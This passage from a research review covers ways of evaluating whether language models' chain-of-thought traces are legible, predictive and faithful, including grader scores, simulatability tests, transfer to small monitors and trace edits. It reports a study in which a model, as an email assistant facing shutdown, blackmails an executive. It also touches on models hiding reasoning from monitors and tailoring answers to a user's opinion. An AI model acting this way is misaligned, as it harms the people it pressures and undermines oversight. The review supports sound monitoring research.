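so that a zero on either scale gives a zero overall. On GPQA Diamond, the average fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200. On AIME it went from 3.869 to 3.628, and on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, from 3.958 to 3.872. Further training that rewarded chains for being informative about the output recovered 56.3% of the loss on GPQA Diamond and kept 80.2% of the savings in length. That training didn't use the grader's scores as a reward, so the model had not simply learned to please the grader. The scale can thus register changes from ordinary training, although Anwar and colleagues' figures don't show whether people would have noticed the same decline.

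### Reading a score near the ceiling

Emmons and colleagues applied the procedure to five models, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and then with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The percentages are average scores divided by four.

| Model | Readability, Pro grading | Readability, Flash grading | Completeness, Pro grading | Completeness, Flash grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
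| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

A fair number of traces can be imperfect even when the average is this high. Qwen3's 97.3% means that its traces lost an average of 0.107 points each. No trace scored below 2 for readability, so each imperfect one lost one or two points, and between 5% and 11% of Qwen3's traces were imperfect. By the same arithmetic, R1's share was between 2% and 3%. The grader mostly criticized repetitive or convoluted passages, along with some switches into Chinese by R1. On completeness, it found R1 traces that lacked most of the required calculations, and Qwen3 traces that referred to a textbook instead of explaining a step.

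Emmons and colleagues used the second grader to check for favouritism towards a model's own output, and saw no substantial difference. But in their table, R1's readability fell by 1.4 points and Qwen3's by 3.7, while neither Gemini model's scores moved by more than about 0.1. Flash may be stricter about real faults, but because both graders are Gemini models, swapping them can't rule out a preference for the family's style. A grader from another company would be a better test.

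A near-ceiling score shows only that the model wrote ordinary language, and that the grader found the steps there, when the model solved hard benchmark questions under normal conditions. This is still useful, because a later drop would be a warning. The score can't distinguish between two models that both score 99%, and it doesn't test faithfulness. For example, the derivation that the model fitted to the professor's 60 would get a 4 on both scales. The score also doesn't cover a model that is trying to hide its reasoning, which Emmons and colleagues leave to adversarial tests. They advise against training on the scores, since a model could learn to satisfy the grader without becoming more transparent.

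Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses the same two measures and finds that 99.98% of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative of the output. These are shares of transcripts, so they are not strictly comparable with the averages above. The company concludes that the model's traces accurately reflect its reasoning on tasks that need reasoning. The ratings alone can't establish this, so the conclusion depends on the company's account of training, in which most rewards ignored the content of the trace. The trace it presents as representative answers a question that hardly needs written reasoning, about how many of five animals swim better than they fly.

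For newer models, ratings and monitorability have started to diverge. Davies and Bearman, who audited three developers' disclosures up to October 2026, quote Google DeepMind's description of Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as "legible, informative", alongside its admission that the model is harder to monitor than earlier ones. They also cite an OpenAI incident report that includes plain-language interpretations beside the original reasoning of some sub-agents, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. A high score on exam questions may not carry over to those traces, which came from agents at work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on readability but define the term differently, so their figures can't be ranked against one another.

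### Conflicting results for DeepSeek-R1

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, graded 14 models and reached a much less favourable conclusion. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then wrote coherent final answers. Claude models were more legible. Among models trained with the same approach, larger ones tended to be less legible. Traces also tended to be less legible for harder questions.

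Jose also cut traces off at a legibility threshold and had the models continue from there, which reduced accuracy by 53%. He takes this to suggest that the illegible text contributes to performance. But cutting a trace also removes everything after the cut, including any sound steps. To isolate the effect of the illegible text, one would have to replace only those passages, or cut legible traces at matching points and compare the drops in accuracy.

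The largest known cause of the disagreement about R1 is faulty hosting, which nostalgebraist found by repeating the test. The R1-Zero, QwQ and truncation results need the same check before anyone relies on them.

Scoring only traces with correct answers could widen whatever gap remains. In a made-up example, a model answers 100 questions, half of them correctly, and one correct trace and 15 wrong ones contain garbled text. Scoring every trace gives an illegibility rate of 16%, while scoring only the correct ones gives 2%. The filter can also affect how difficult the scored questions are. Emmons and colleagues used very hard benchmarks, where Jose's trend would predict poor readability, but the questions R1 got right were probably among the easier ones for it.

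Scores also depend on the rubric and the judge. Emmons and colleagues tell the grader that confused reasoning can still earn a 4, whereas Jose's judge sometimes marked down text that was merely hard to follow. *CLORE* (2026) uses a broader rubric, asking judges to estimate what percentage of a trace is illegible or irrelevant to the task. A long digression raises that percentage but need not lower the trace's score on the scale of Emmons and colleagues. To separate these causes, a researcher could store one set of R1 traces, record the host and settings, and grade the set with each prompt and each judge. The researcher could then repeat the calculation without the wrong answers.

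### Ratings by people

R1 did poorly with human readers as well. Bhambri and colleagues showed each participant five short sets of facts about a person, each with a question about events that overlapped in time, the model's answer and a trace. Asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, participants gave R1's traces 3.46 out of 5, against 4.84 for the traces that an algorithm had assembled. Readers of R1's traces rated the mental demand at 4.65, compared with 2.31. (The paper labels these figures medians, but whole-number ratings can't have a median of 3.46, so they are probably means.)

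On a scale from 1 to 5, a rating of 3.46 is 62% of the way up, far from the 99.2% that a model grader gave R1. But the participants rated how confusing the text was, while the model grader was told to accept wandering and repetition. The participants also rated traces on easy questions, which make R1's long deliberations look worse and which Emmons and colleagues exclude. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that later studies hire experts to rate traces on mathematics and code. Neither study shows how readable experts find R1's traces on problems that R1 needs to reason about.

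Participants also preferred tidied versions. GPT-4o-mini's summaries of R1's traces, each under 100 words, scored 4.54 on the same question. A good rating for a summary is therefore weak evidence about the trace behind it. The public interfaces of commercial models often return summaries, so Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude and Gemini out of their comparison.

### Checking a model judge

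A strong model can decode Base64, follow several languages at once and reconstruct a garbled sentence from context. The damaged traces show that the judge can disregard this skill when the text is obviously encoded. Mild shorthand is harder to handle because the judge may parse it with no sign of difficulty. To check for this, a researcher can ask people with the user's expertise to restate individual steps in their own words, and see whether they fail on traces the judge rated 4. Davies and Bearman recommend calibrating the judge against human ratings and reporting scores by type of task.

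Agreement between judge and people needs a suitable statistic. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compares ten model judges with lawyers using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same trace, and $D_e$ is the difference expected if the scores were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. When most scores are near the top of the scale, alpha can be low even though the raters agree on nearly every trace. For example, if a person and a model each give 99 of 100 traces a 4 and one trace a 3, but choose different traces for the 3, they agree on 98% of traces and their alpha is about zero. The calibration set should therefore include plenty of mediocre and damaged traces.

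Judges may also fill gaps from their own knowledge. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's abilities implicitly determine which steps a trace may skip without losing points. To check for this, researchers can delete a necessary step from many traces. If completeness scores fall less on questions the judge can solve by itself than on questions it can't, the judge is probably supplying the step. It also helps to give the judge a list of required steps and have it quote the sentence that contains each one. In the legal study, lawyers and models similarly mark whether an answer covers a particular issue and resolves it correctly. Another safeguard is to test how well traces help weaker models reach the answer. GPT-OSS 120B scored 96.7% for completeness but came eleventh of twelve when Roytburg and colleagues ran this test. Du and colleagues found that even a judge that finds every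 step may not identify which ones mattered.

A judge may give a trace a higher score than its reasoning deserves because the prose is polished. One direct test is to have the judge score two rewrites of the same trace, one that keeps every step but in clumsy notes, and one that reads smoothly but omits half the steps. The completeness score should stay the same for the first and fall for the second. Outside evidence can also help the judge look beyond style. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) gives its judges a chess engine's analysis of the position along with the trace. It also reports its three judges' scores separately, which shows disagreements that an average, like the one in *CLORE*, would hide. Neither outside evidence nor separate reporting removes a bias that all the judges share. Having the judge reason before scoring is an easy improvement, at least for ordinary prose,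 where *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) found substantial gains over immediate answers.

### Why the scales need words

With continuous states, a researcher can still choose hard questions and discard wrong answers, since neither step involves reading the trace, but the grading doesn't work. Six continuous states from GPT-2 Small are 4,608 numbers, which would get a 0 for readability if printed on a page, whatever they encoded. Every latent model would get a 0, so the score couldn't distinguish a state that encodes the reasoning steps from one that contains noise.

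Completeness looks more promising than readability, since an unreadable trace can still get a full score if an expert can decode it. That works for German and Base64, which have public rules anyone can apply. A continuous state has no such rules, so the grader would be scoring a decoder's sentences, and either the decoder or the grader could add a step that the state lacks.

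## Testing whether a reader can predict the model from its trace

A grade is an opinion about a trace, whereas a prediction can turn out to be wrong. In a prediction test, a reader sees the trace and predicts the model's output, and the experimenter compares the two. Researchers call a model *simulatable* to the extent that a reader succeeds at this. The basic score is the gain from the trace:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{with trace}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{without trace})$$

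The reader and the questions are the same in both conditions, and the reader has to predict the model's own output, right or wrong. If a model answers 50 to the problem about John's books, a reader who predicts 60 has failed, even though 60 is correct. The subtraction matters because many outputs are easy to guess. Anyone who can do the arithmetic will predict 60 from the question alone, so when the model answers 60, even a perfectly clear trace can't improve the prediction. A trace can help only when the question leaves the reader unsure or mistaken about the model's answer.

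### When the trace gives the answer away

Most chains of thought end by stating the answer, as in "The answer is 60." This causes a problem called *leakage*, in which a reader can predict the model's answer perfectly by copying that statement, even though it explains nothing.

Deleting the answer from the trace is rarely enough. Without its result, John's trace still contains "1200/20", which any reader can calculate. Deleting that expression as well removes a step that the test was supposed to assess.

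Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, keep the traces whole and sort them into two groups. They have the reader predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. If the prediction is correct, the explanation counts as leaking ($k_i = 1$); otherwise it does not ($k_i = 0$). They then compute the gain within each group and average the two:

$$\mathrm{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\,k_i = k} \Big( \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i] \Big), \qquad \mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{LAS}_0 + \mathrm{LAS}_1\right)$$

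Here $x_i$ is the question, $\hat{e}_i$ is the explanation and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's output. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the reader correctly predicts $\hat{y}_i$ from what is to the right of the bar.

Suppose a reader makes predictions for 100 questions, and 80 of the traces leak:

| Group | Traces | Correct without trace | Correct with trace | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 80 | +40 points |
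| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 9 | −15 points |
| All | 100 | 60 | 89 | +29 points |

The traces made the reader's predictions worse where it had nothing to copy, even though the overall gain of 29 points suggests that the traces are informative. The adjusted score, (40 − 15)/2 = 12.5 points, is still positive, but copying could account for all of it, because the adjustment reduces the weight of the leaking group without removing the copying inside it. Reporting the two groups separately is therefore more informative than reporting the average.

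The adjustment can still change a conclusion. On a set of common-sense questions, Hase and colleagues found that their reader predicted outputs correctly 92.31% of the time with one system's explanations and 90.11% of the time with explanations written by people. After adjustment, the system's explanations scored −1.31, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the human explanations scored 14.73.

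Leakage isn't a fault in itself. By the same test, about 85% of the human explanations on that dataset leaked, as did about 97% on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. A chain of thought that derives its answer will nearly always leak, so the non-leaking group may be small and unusual. The sorting is also imprecise, because a reader who guesses the answer to a yes/no question from an uninformative trace is right half the time, and the trace then counts as leaking.

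### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Copying becomes much less useful if the reader sees the original question, the model's answer and its explanation, then has to predict the model's answer to a related question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this *counterfactual simulatability*. If John has four books to write instead of three, a reader who copies 60 gets it wrong, but applying the method in the trace gives 80.

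The same approach can expose the derivation that a model built to match the professor's number. A reader of the trace would still expect the model to answer 60 after the professor's line is deleted from the prompt. If the model gives a different answer, the trace was misleading.

Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was reasonable about Morocco, but it was misleading about how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

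Their main score is *precision*:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}\left[h(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

$C^*$ is the set of changed questions whose answers the reader can infer from the explanation, $h(x')$ is the answer the reader infers, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. The score excludes questions that the explanation has no bearing on. A second score, *generality*, is higher when the questions in $C^*$ are more varied.

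GPT-4's explanations had a precision of a little over 80% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. Chen and colleagues did not test readers without the explanation, so the score doesn't show how much the explanations helped. A reader might do fairly well by repeating the original answer. But precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the team made a model justify the answer it had rejected, so the score does respond to bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found an explanation, so plausibility ratings can't replace a prediction test.

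A changed question can also depend on information that the explanation doesn't contain. In another of their examples, a model reasons that a hummingbird (2 grams) is heavier than a pea (1 gram), and the changed question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore keep the changes small. They pair each real record, such as a description of a heart patient, with another that differs in at most two features.

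### Explanations written before and after the answer

If traces help readers predict a model because the model used them, a chain of thought should help more than an explanation the model writes after answering. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) compared the two on StrategyQA, using explanations of both kinds from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each question was changed in seven ways. Models wrote three kinds of changed question freely, and the other four followed a recipe: overturn an assumption, replace a key term, change a word such as "all" to "some", or add background facts.

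| Model reader | Gain from chain of thought | Gain from later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (weaker) | 0.302 | 0.315 |
| GPT-4.1 (stronger) | 0.149 | 0.156 |

They also recruited 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers for 50 items, each with seven changed questions. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% of the time with them. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The phase with explanations came second, so familiarity with the task may have contributed to both changes. One participant abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

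The model readers gained far more than the people, mainly because of a difference in scoring. The volunteers had to choose yes or no, but the model readers could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer. For example, on the questions that added background facts, GPT-4's chains raised the weaker reader's score from 60.3% to 81.8% because it guessed on 94.8% of the questions instead of 67.4%. Its accuracy when it did guess fell from 89.4% to 86.3%.

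Replacing every refusal with a coin toss would change those scores to 76.6% and 84.4%, reducing the gain from 21.5 points to about 8. The same correction to the averages in the table gives gains of about 0.13 and 0.17 for the weaker reader, and 0.07 and 0.08 for the stronger one. The small differences between the two kinds of explanation deserve little weight, because some of the detailed figures can't be right. In one condition, the weaker reader made a prediction on 62.2% of questions but had an overall accuracy of 69.4%, which is impossible if refusals count as wrong.

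Explanations that a model wrote after its answer predicted its behaviour at least as well as its chains of thought did. These explanations cannot have helped to produce the answer, so high predictive value is not evidence that a trace took part in the computation. It is not evidence against it either, since a model could depend on its chain of thought and still write an equally informative explanation afterwards.

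Mayne and colleagues provide stronger evidence for this by swapping explanations between models. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, then replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the readers' errors and the borrowed ones removed 31.7%. For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%. The borrowed explanations could not have contributed to the original answers, but they provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The models' own explanations had a consistent advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points across five families, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as knowledge that a model has about itself. This advantage is a better estimate than the full gain of what is specific to a model's own account.

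The two kinds of explanation do not always improve predictions equally. In a June 2026 follow-up, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passages don't answer. Chains of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4.5 for later explanations. But much of this gain came from information about the task, since Llama-3's chains improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2.

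Changing the question may also have failed to prevent leakage, because both questions were about the same passage and the trace could already contain the new answer. In one example, the changed question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain already contains the observation that the passage doesn't mention that office.

### Letting a weaker model continue the trace

Transfer utility, from Roytburg and colleagues, measures whether a reader given part of a trace can finish the problem correctly. The correct answer is also the model's answer here, because the comparison includes only problems that all the large models solved.

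The team divided each trace into sentences and cut it off at every third one. Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, received each partial trace and could write up to 1,024 more tokens before answering. For each large model $T$, this gives a curve of the small models' accuracy against the percentage $x$ of the trace they had seen:

$$\mu_T(x) = \underset{W}{\operatorname{mean}}\;\underset{p}{\operatorname{mean}}\; a_{W,p}(x), \qquad \mathrm{FOTU}(T) = \underset{x}{\operatorname{mean}}\; \mu_T(x)$$

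Here $a_{W,p}(x)$ is the accuracy of small model $W$ on trace $p$ at point $x$. The inner mean covers every trace with a result at $x$, and the outer mean covers the two small models. First-order transfer utility (FOTU) is the average height of the curve over all percentages. If a small model starts to answer correctly halfway through every trace, FOTU is about 0.5. The formula doesn't subtract the small models' accuracy without a trace, but subtracting it wouldn't change the ranking, because every large model is tested on the same problems with the same readers.

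A trace that states the answer in its first sentence would get a FOTU near 1. To detect this, Roytburg and colleagues record the point at which each small model first answers correctly, and compute how spread out those points are:

$$\mathrm{SOTU}(T) = \underset{W}{\operatorname{mean}} \left( -\frac{1}{\log N} \sum_{x} q_W(x) \log q_W(x) \right)$$

where $q_W(x)$ is the share of traces whose first correct answer from small model $W$ comes at $x$, and $N$ is the number of points on the percentage grid. This catches a model that always gives the answer away at the same point. It would miss one that gives the answer away in a single sentence at a different point each time, since the shares would then be evenly spread.

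The full collection has 84,396 traces from 12 models on 7,033 problems in mathematics, science and law-school logic. Roytburg and colleagues report that all 12 models solved 1,761 of the problems, which leaves about 21,000 traces for the comparison. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked eleventh on FOTU. They also report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and FOTU, and −0.37 after controlling for length.

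Their conclusion that the best-performing models rank lowest overstates the pattern. Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy and first for FOTU, and DeepSeek-R1 was fourth for accuracy and third for FOTU. Across the 12 models in their overall table, the rank correlation between the two is only about −0.17. There is good evidence that an accurate model can write traces that weaker models struggle to use, but not that accuracy generally causes this.

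Length is a serious confounder. Longer traces do better, with a correlation of 0.68, presumably because half of a long trace contains more working than half of a short one. When the team statistically removed the effect of length, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the original, so length explains only part of the order. To check for leakage, they used only the portion of each trace before the correct answer first appeared. This ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original, and 0.61 in the worst case. This test is stricter than deleting the final line, but a small model can still work out the answer if the remaining text ends with a calculation such as "1200/20".

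Models with higher transfer utility also wrote mathematics traces that small monitors could check more reliably. When the team planted errors in these traces, the correlation between FOTU and the monitor's precision (the share of flagged traces that were wrong) was 0.90, or 0.84 after controlling for length. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared after controlling for length. A small monitor can recheck a calculation from the trace, but checking a scientific claim can require facts that the monitor lacks.

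None of this shows how the large model reached its answer, and a textbook solution would probably score very well. Transfer utility is best understood as a test of whether a trace includes the steps a particular reader needs. It avoids the problem of a strong grader silently filling in missing steps, because here a missing step keeps the reader from reaching the answer.

### The reader and the base rate

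A strong reader can often predict the model without the trace, and a weak one may be unable to use it. In the January study, GPT-4.1 gained half as much as GPT-3.5-turbo from the same explanations. On questions with added facts, GPT-4.1 already scored 62.7% without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo, so it had less room to improve. A higher gain can therefore be due to a weaker reader rather than a clearer trace.

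Rankings of models may be more stable than the gains. Roytburg and colleagues found that the FOTU rankings from their two small readers had a correlation of about 0.90. But model readers are a doubtful substitute for people. In the January study, model readers agreed with the volunteers' yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. Hase and colleagues, who acted as readers themselves for 600 items, found that people and models were each better at predicting their own kind.

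The base rate is how often the reader would be right with no trace, or with a trivial strategy. In the January study, the models changed their answers on 35% of the questions that added facts and 53% of those that overturned an assumption. A reader who always predicted the original answer would be right 65% of the time on the first set and 47% on the second. Part of any difference in reader accuracy between the two sets therefore comes from how often the models changed their answers.

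Mayne and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If seeing the trace raises a reader's accuracy from 90% to 95%, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 50%, because the error rate halves. A rise from 50% to 60% gives an NSG of 20%. When accuracy without the trace is close to 100%, a few lucky predictions can change the NSG considerably, so papers should report accuracy both with and without the trace. The 18 models tested had NSGs between 11.0% and 36.5%, which correspond to raw gains of only 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

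The score also can't reach its maximum of 100% if the model doesn't always give the same answer. Mayne and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer each question many times, and calculated that even a reader who knew its most common answer to every question would score only 77.8%. The model's measured score was 35.6%.

An average can hide harmful traces. About 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five of their readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

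### Training a model to be predictable

Developers can also use the prediction test as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this with hints of the kind in John's problem, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. The model answers each question with and without the hint. A second model reads the chain from the hinted version and predicts the answer to the unhinted one. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain to state whether the hint influenced it, making up to ten attempts until the second model predicts correctly. Training then favours the chains that led to correct predictions and penalises those that did not.

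Accuracy would be a poor score here. If a hint changes 20 answers out of 100, a monitor that never reports any influence is right 80% of the time. Hase and Potts use the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

TPR is the share of real influences that the monitor detects, and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. A monitor that never reports influence scores zero.

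Training raised this score for GPT-OSS-120B by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, detection rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. In an ethics question about eating a husband's doughnut, the trained model wrote that it would otherwise condemn the act but was adjusting its answer to the user's opinion. The improvement extended to kinds of hint that were not used in training, so the model had not just memorised a sentence for each hint.

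But the reader's accuracy rose by only about two points on general changed questions, which had no hints. On two of the four datasets, it rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because the chains had become more informative. Hase and Potts could tell because a reader who didn't see the chain improved as well. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-235B, training raised the score from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. The gains from training on hints didn't carry over to the general questions, or vice versa.

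If a developer trains a model on a prediction score, that score is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness, because the model's traces may now include only the influences that were tested in training. A fair evaluation needs a different reader and kinds of influence that were absent from training. It should also report how accurately the reader predicts the model without the trace, both before and after training.

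### What the test needs for continuous states

The prediction score can be computed even when a model doesn't reason in text, because a latent model's answers to changed questions are as easy to collect as any other model's. But a decoder such as SIM-CoT's first has to translate the latent states into words for the reader.

Hong and Roth scored translated evidence in this way in their June study. They identified the parts of a passage that most influenced a model's answer, put them into sentences and gave them to the reader. A fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence produced gains of 10 to 17 points, but the gains were only about 2 points when a language model rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose. The wording can therefore affect scores more than many of the differences that researchers want to measure. A comparison of two latent models should use the same decoder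 design and output format for both, and a comparison with written reasoning should put the written steps into that format too.

The decoder also needs its own control, because it may produce plausible steps whatever the state contains. The experimenter can give it states from a different question, or random vectors of the same size, and measure the reader's gain from the resulting text. Only the gain beyond that level is evidence about the states.

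Suitable questions are harder to find. Coconut and CODI needed their continuous states only on arithmetic, where a competent reader can predict a correct answer from the question alone. The informative cases are therefore the model's mistakes, and CODI on GPT-2 gets more than half of the GSM8K problems wrong. If the model answers 50 to the problem about John's books, a good decoder should reveal the mistaken figure of 1,000 pages and lead the reader to predict 50. A decoder that has mainly learned to write correct solutions would produce 1,200 and lead the reader to predict 60.

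For transfer utility, the small model could receive the decoded text of the first one, two or three states. With six states, the curve would have only seven points, including the one with no trace. Passing the vectors themselves to a different model wouldn't work without further training, because each model has its own internal representation.

Another option is to train a reader that takes vectors as input, which removes the need for a decoder. Usable information is one way to score such a reader. But the reader's power then needs a limit. Chen and colleagues observe that a model's raw weights predict its behaviour perfectly if the reader is the model itself, although no person could learn anything from them. Continuous states have the same problem, because the rest of the latent model can always turn them into its answer.

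## Testing whether written reasoning affects the answer and reports its causes

A successful prediction does not show that the model used its trace. To test whether it did, a researcher changes the trace, runs the model again and compares the answers. To test whether the trace reports the causes of the answer, the researcher changes the prompt, usually by adding a hint, and looks for the hint in the trace.

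### Editing the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four edits to the trace: cutting it short, inserting an error, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with filler. All four are still used, for example in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares how much models rely on written reasoning in languages with more and less training data. Other researchers delete single steps, or resample by having the model write the rest of the trace again from a chosen point.

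| Intervention | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and require an answer | Causal relevance of the missing part | The model does the missing work in its layers |
| Insert an error and let the model continue | Causal relevance of one step | The model notices the error and corrects it |
| Paraphrase | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information | A code in the numbers or the order of steps survives |
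| Replace the text with filler | Causal relevance of the content, or the benefit of extra positions | The model has rarely seen such input |
| Delete one step | Causal relevance of that step | Another step restores it or makes it redundant |
| Resample from a point | How much a step shifts the likely answer | A necessary step scores zero if the model always writes it |

None of these edits establishes faithfulness, because a trace can influence the answer and still misdescribe the computation.

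Lanham and colleagues ran their tests on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For truncation, they stopped each chain after every sentence in turn and required an answer. If $m(u)$ is the share of answers that match the original when the model has seen a fraction $u$ of the chain, their score is the area over that curve:

$$\mathrm{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(u)\,du$$

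A score of 0 means the chain never changed the answer. The model scored 0.44 on AQuA (algebra word problems) and 0.02 on ARC Easy (grade-school science questions), where its accuracy was 96% with or without a chain. A high score does not mean the chain helped. On LogiQA (logic questions), the score was 0.26 but the chain raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

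An early answer shows only what the model can do without the rest of the chain. If someone stops the chain about John's books after 3\*400=1200, the model may do the division in its layers and answer 60. If the model had continued, it might still have copied the 60 from its written division.

Inserted errors changed more answers than truncation did on every task. But a changed answer doesn't prove that the model followed the edited reasoning. In one example, the error changed 24% of a group to 20%, and the model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It chose 4.67%, although the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. If 1200 becomes 1400 and the model still answers 60, it may have ignored the chain, or it may have read the chain and detected the error. The researcher has to check the continuation for a correction, but the model may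 have made the correction in its layers without writing it down.

Paraphrasing a chain of reasoning tests whether its exact wording carries information that readers can't see. If it does, rewording the chain should lower accuracy, but Lanham and colleagues found almost no change. They withheld the question from the paraphrasing model to keep it from steering the reasoning towards the right answer. Individual answers could still have changed, since accuracy stays the same when as many answers become right as become wrong.

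The filler test has two versions, which support different conclusions. Lanham and colleagues tested whether rows of dots raised accuracy above the level without a chain, which would have meant that the model could use the extra positions for unwritten computation. They found no gain, though other researchers have trained models that do benefit from filler. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole chain with a single "..." and count the chain as relevant if the answer changes.

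### Unusual text, repairs and redundant steps

An edited trace is often one that the model would never have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied how much this matters in a scenario where a model acting as an email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The team took traces in which the model went on to blackmail him and inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives.

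Sentences written by hand or borrowed from other traces barely changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences sampled from the model at the same point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail. In its next few words, the model did not react to 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of the sampled ones. Unfamiliar wording may not explain the whole difference, because the content of the sampled sentences may also suit the situation better. Still, when a handwritten edit has no effect, that is weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't affect the answer.

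Models also restore content deleted from their traces. If a researcher deletes "3\*400=1200", the model may write it again a sentence later. Macar and colleagues measure this as *resilience*, the number of rounds of resampling before a sentence's content stops coming back. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their absence had almost no effect on the decision, whereas sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect.

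However, part of the measured effect of planning sentences comes from how the team selected continuations. To measure the effect of losing a sentence's content, the team kept only continuations in which that content never reappeared, and a trace in which a plan to threaten the executive never comes up again is unlikely to end in a threat.

Redundancy can also mislead a test that deletes one calculation at a time. Suppose the model works out John's answer as 1200/20=60, then checks it by calculating 400/20=20 and 3\*20=60. Deleting either calculation leaves the answer at 60, so the test would find both irrelevant, even if the model needs at least one of them. The researcher should also delete them together to check for this.

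*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses synthetic tasks, with 100 examples each, to vary redundancy. When a film review contained conflicting judgements, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, removing a reasoning step changed the answer in 28% to 35% of cases for three of the four models. Conflict generally made steps more necessary for these three models, but one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, changed its answer even more often on sequential arithmetic, in 43% of cases.

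The fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, had necessity scores of at least 66% on every task and 100% on reviews with a single cue. The paper interprets this as genuine dependence on reasoning, and notes that the model's accuracy was 0% when it had to answer directly. Guessing between positive and negative would give about 50%, so if the 0% figure includes those choices, the model may have failed to produce a usable answer without its reasoning. Its high necessity scores would then partly reflect the response format it was trained to use.

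### The advantage of a step

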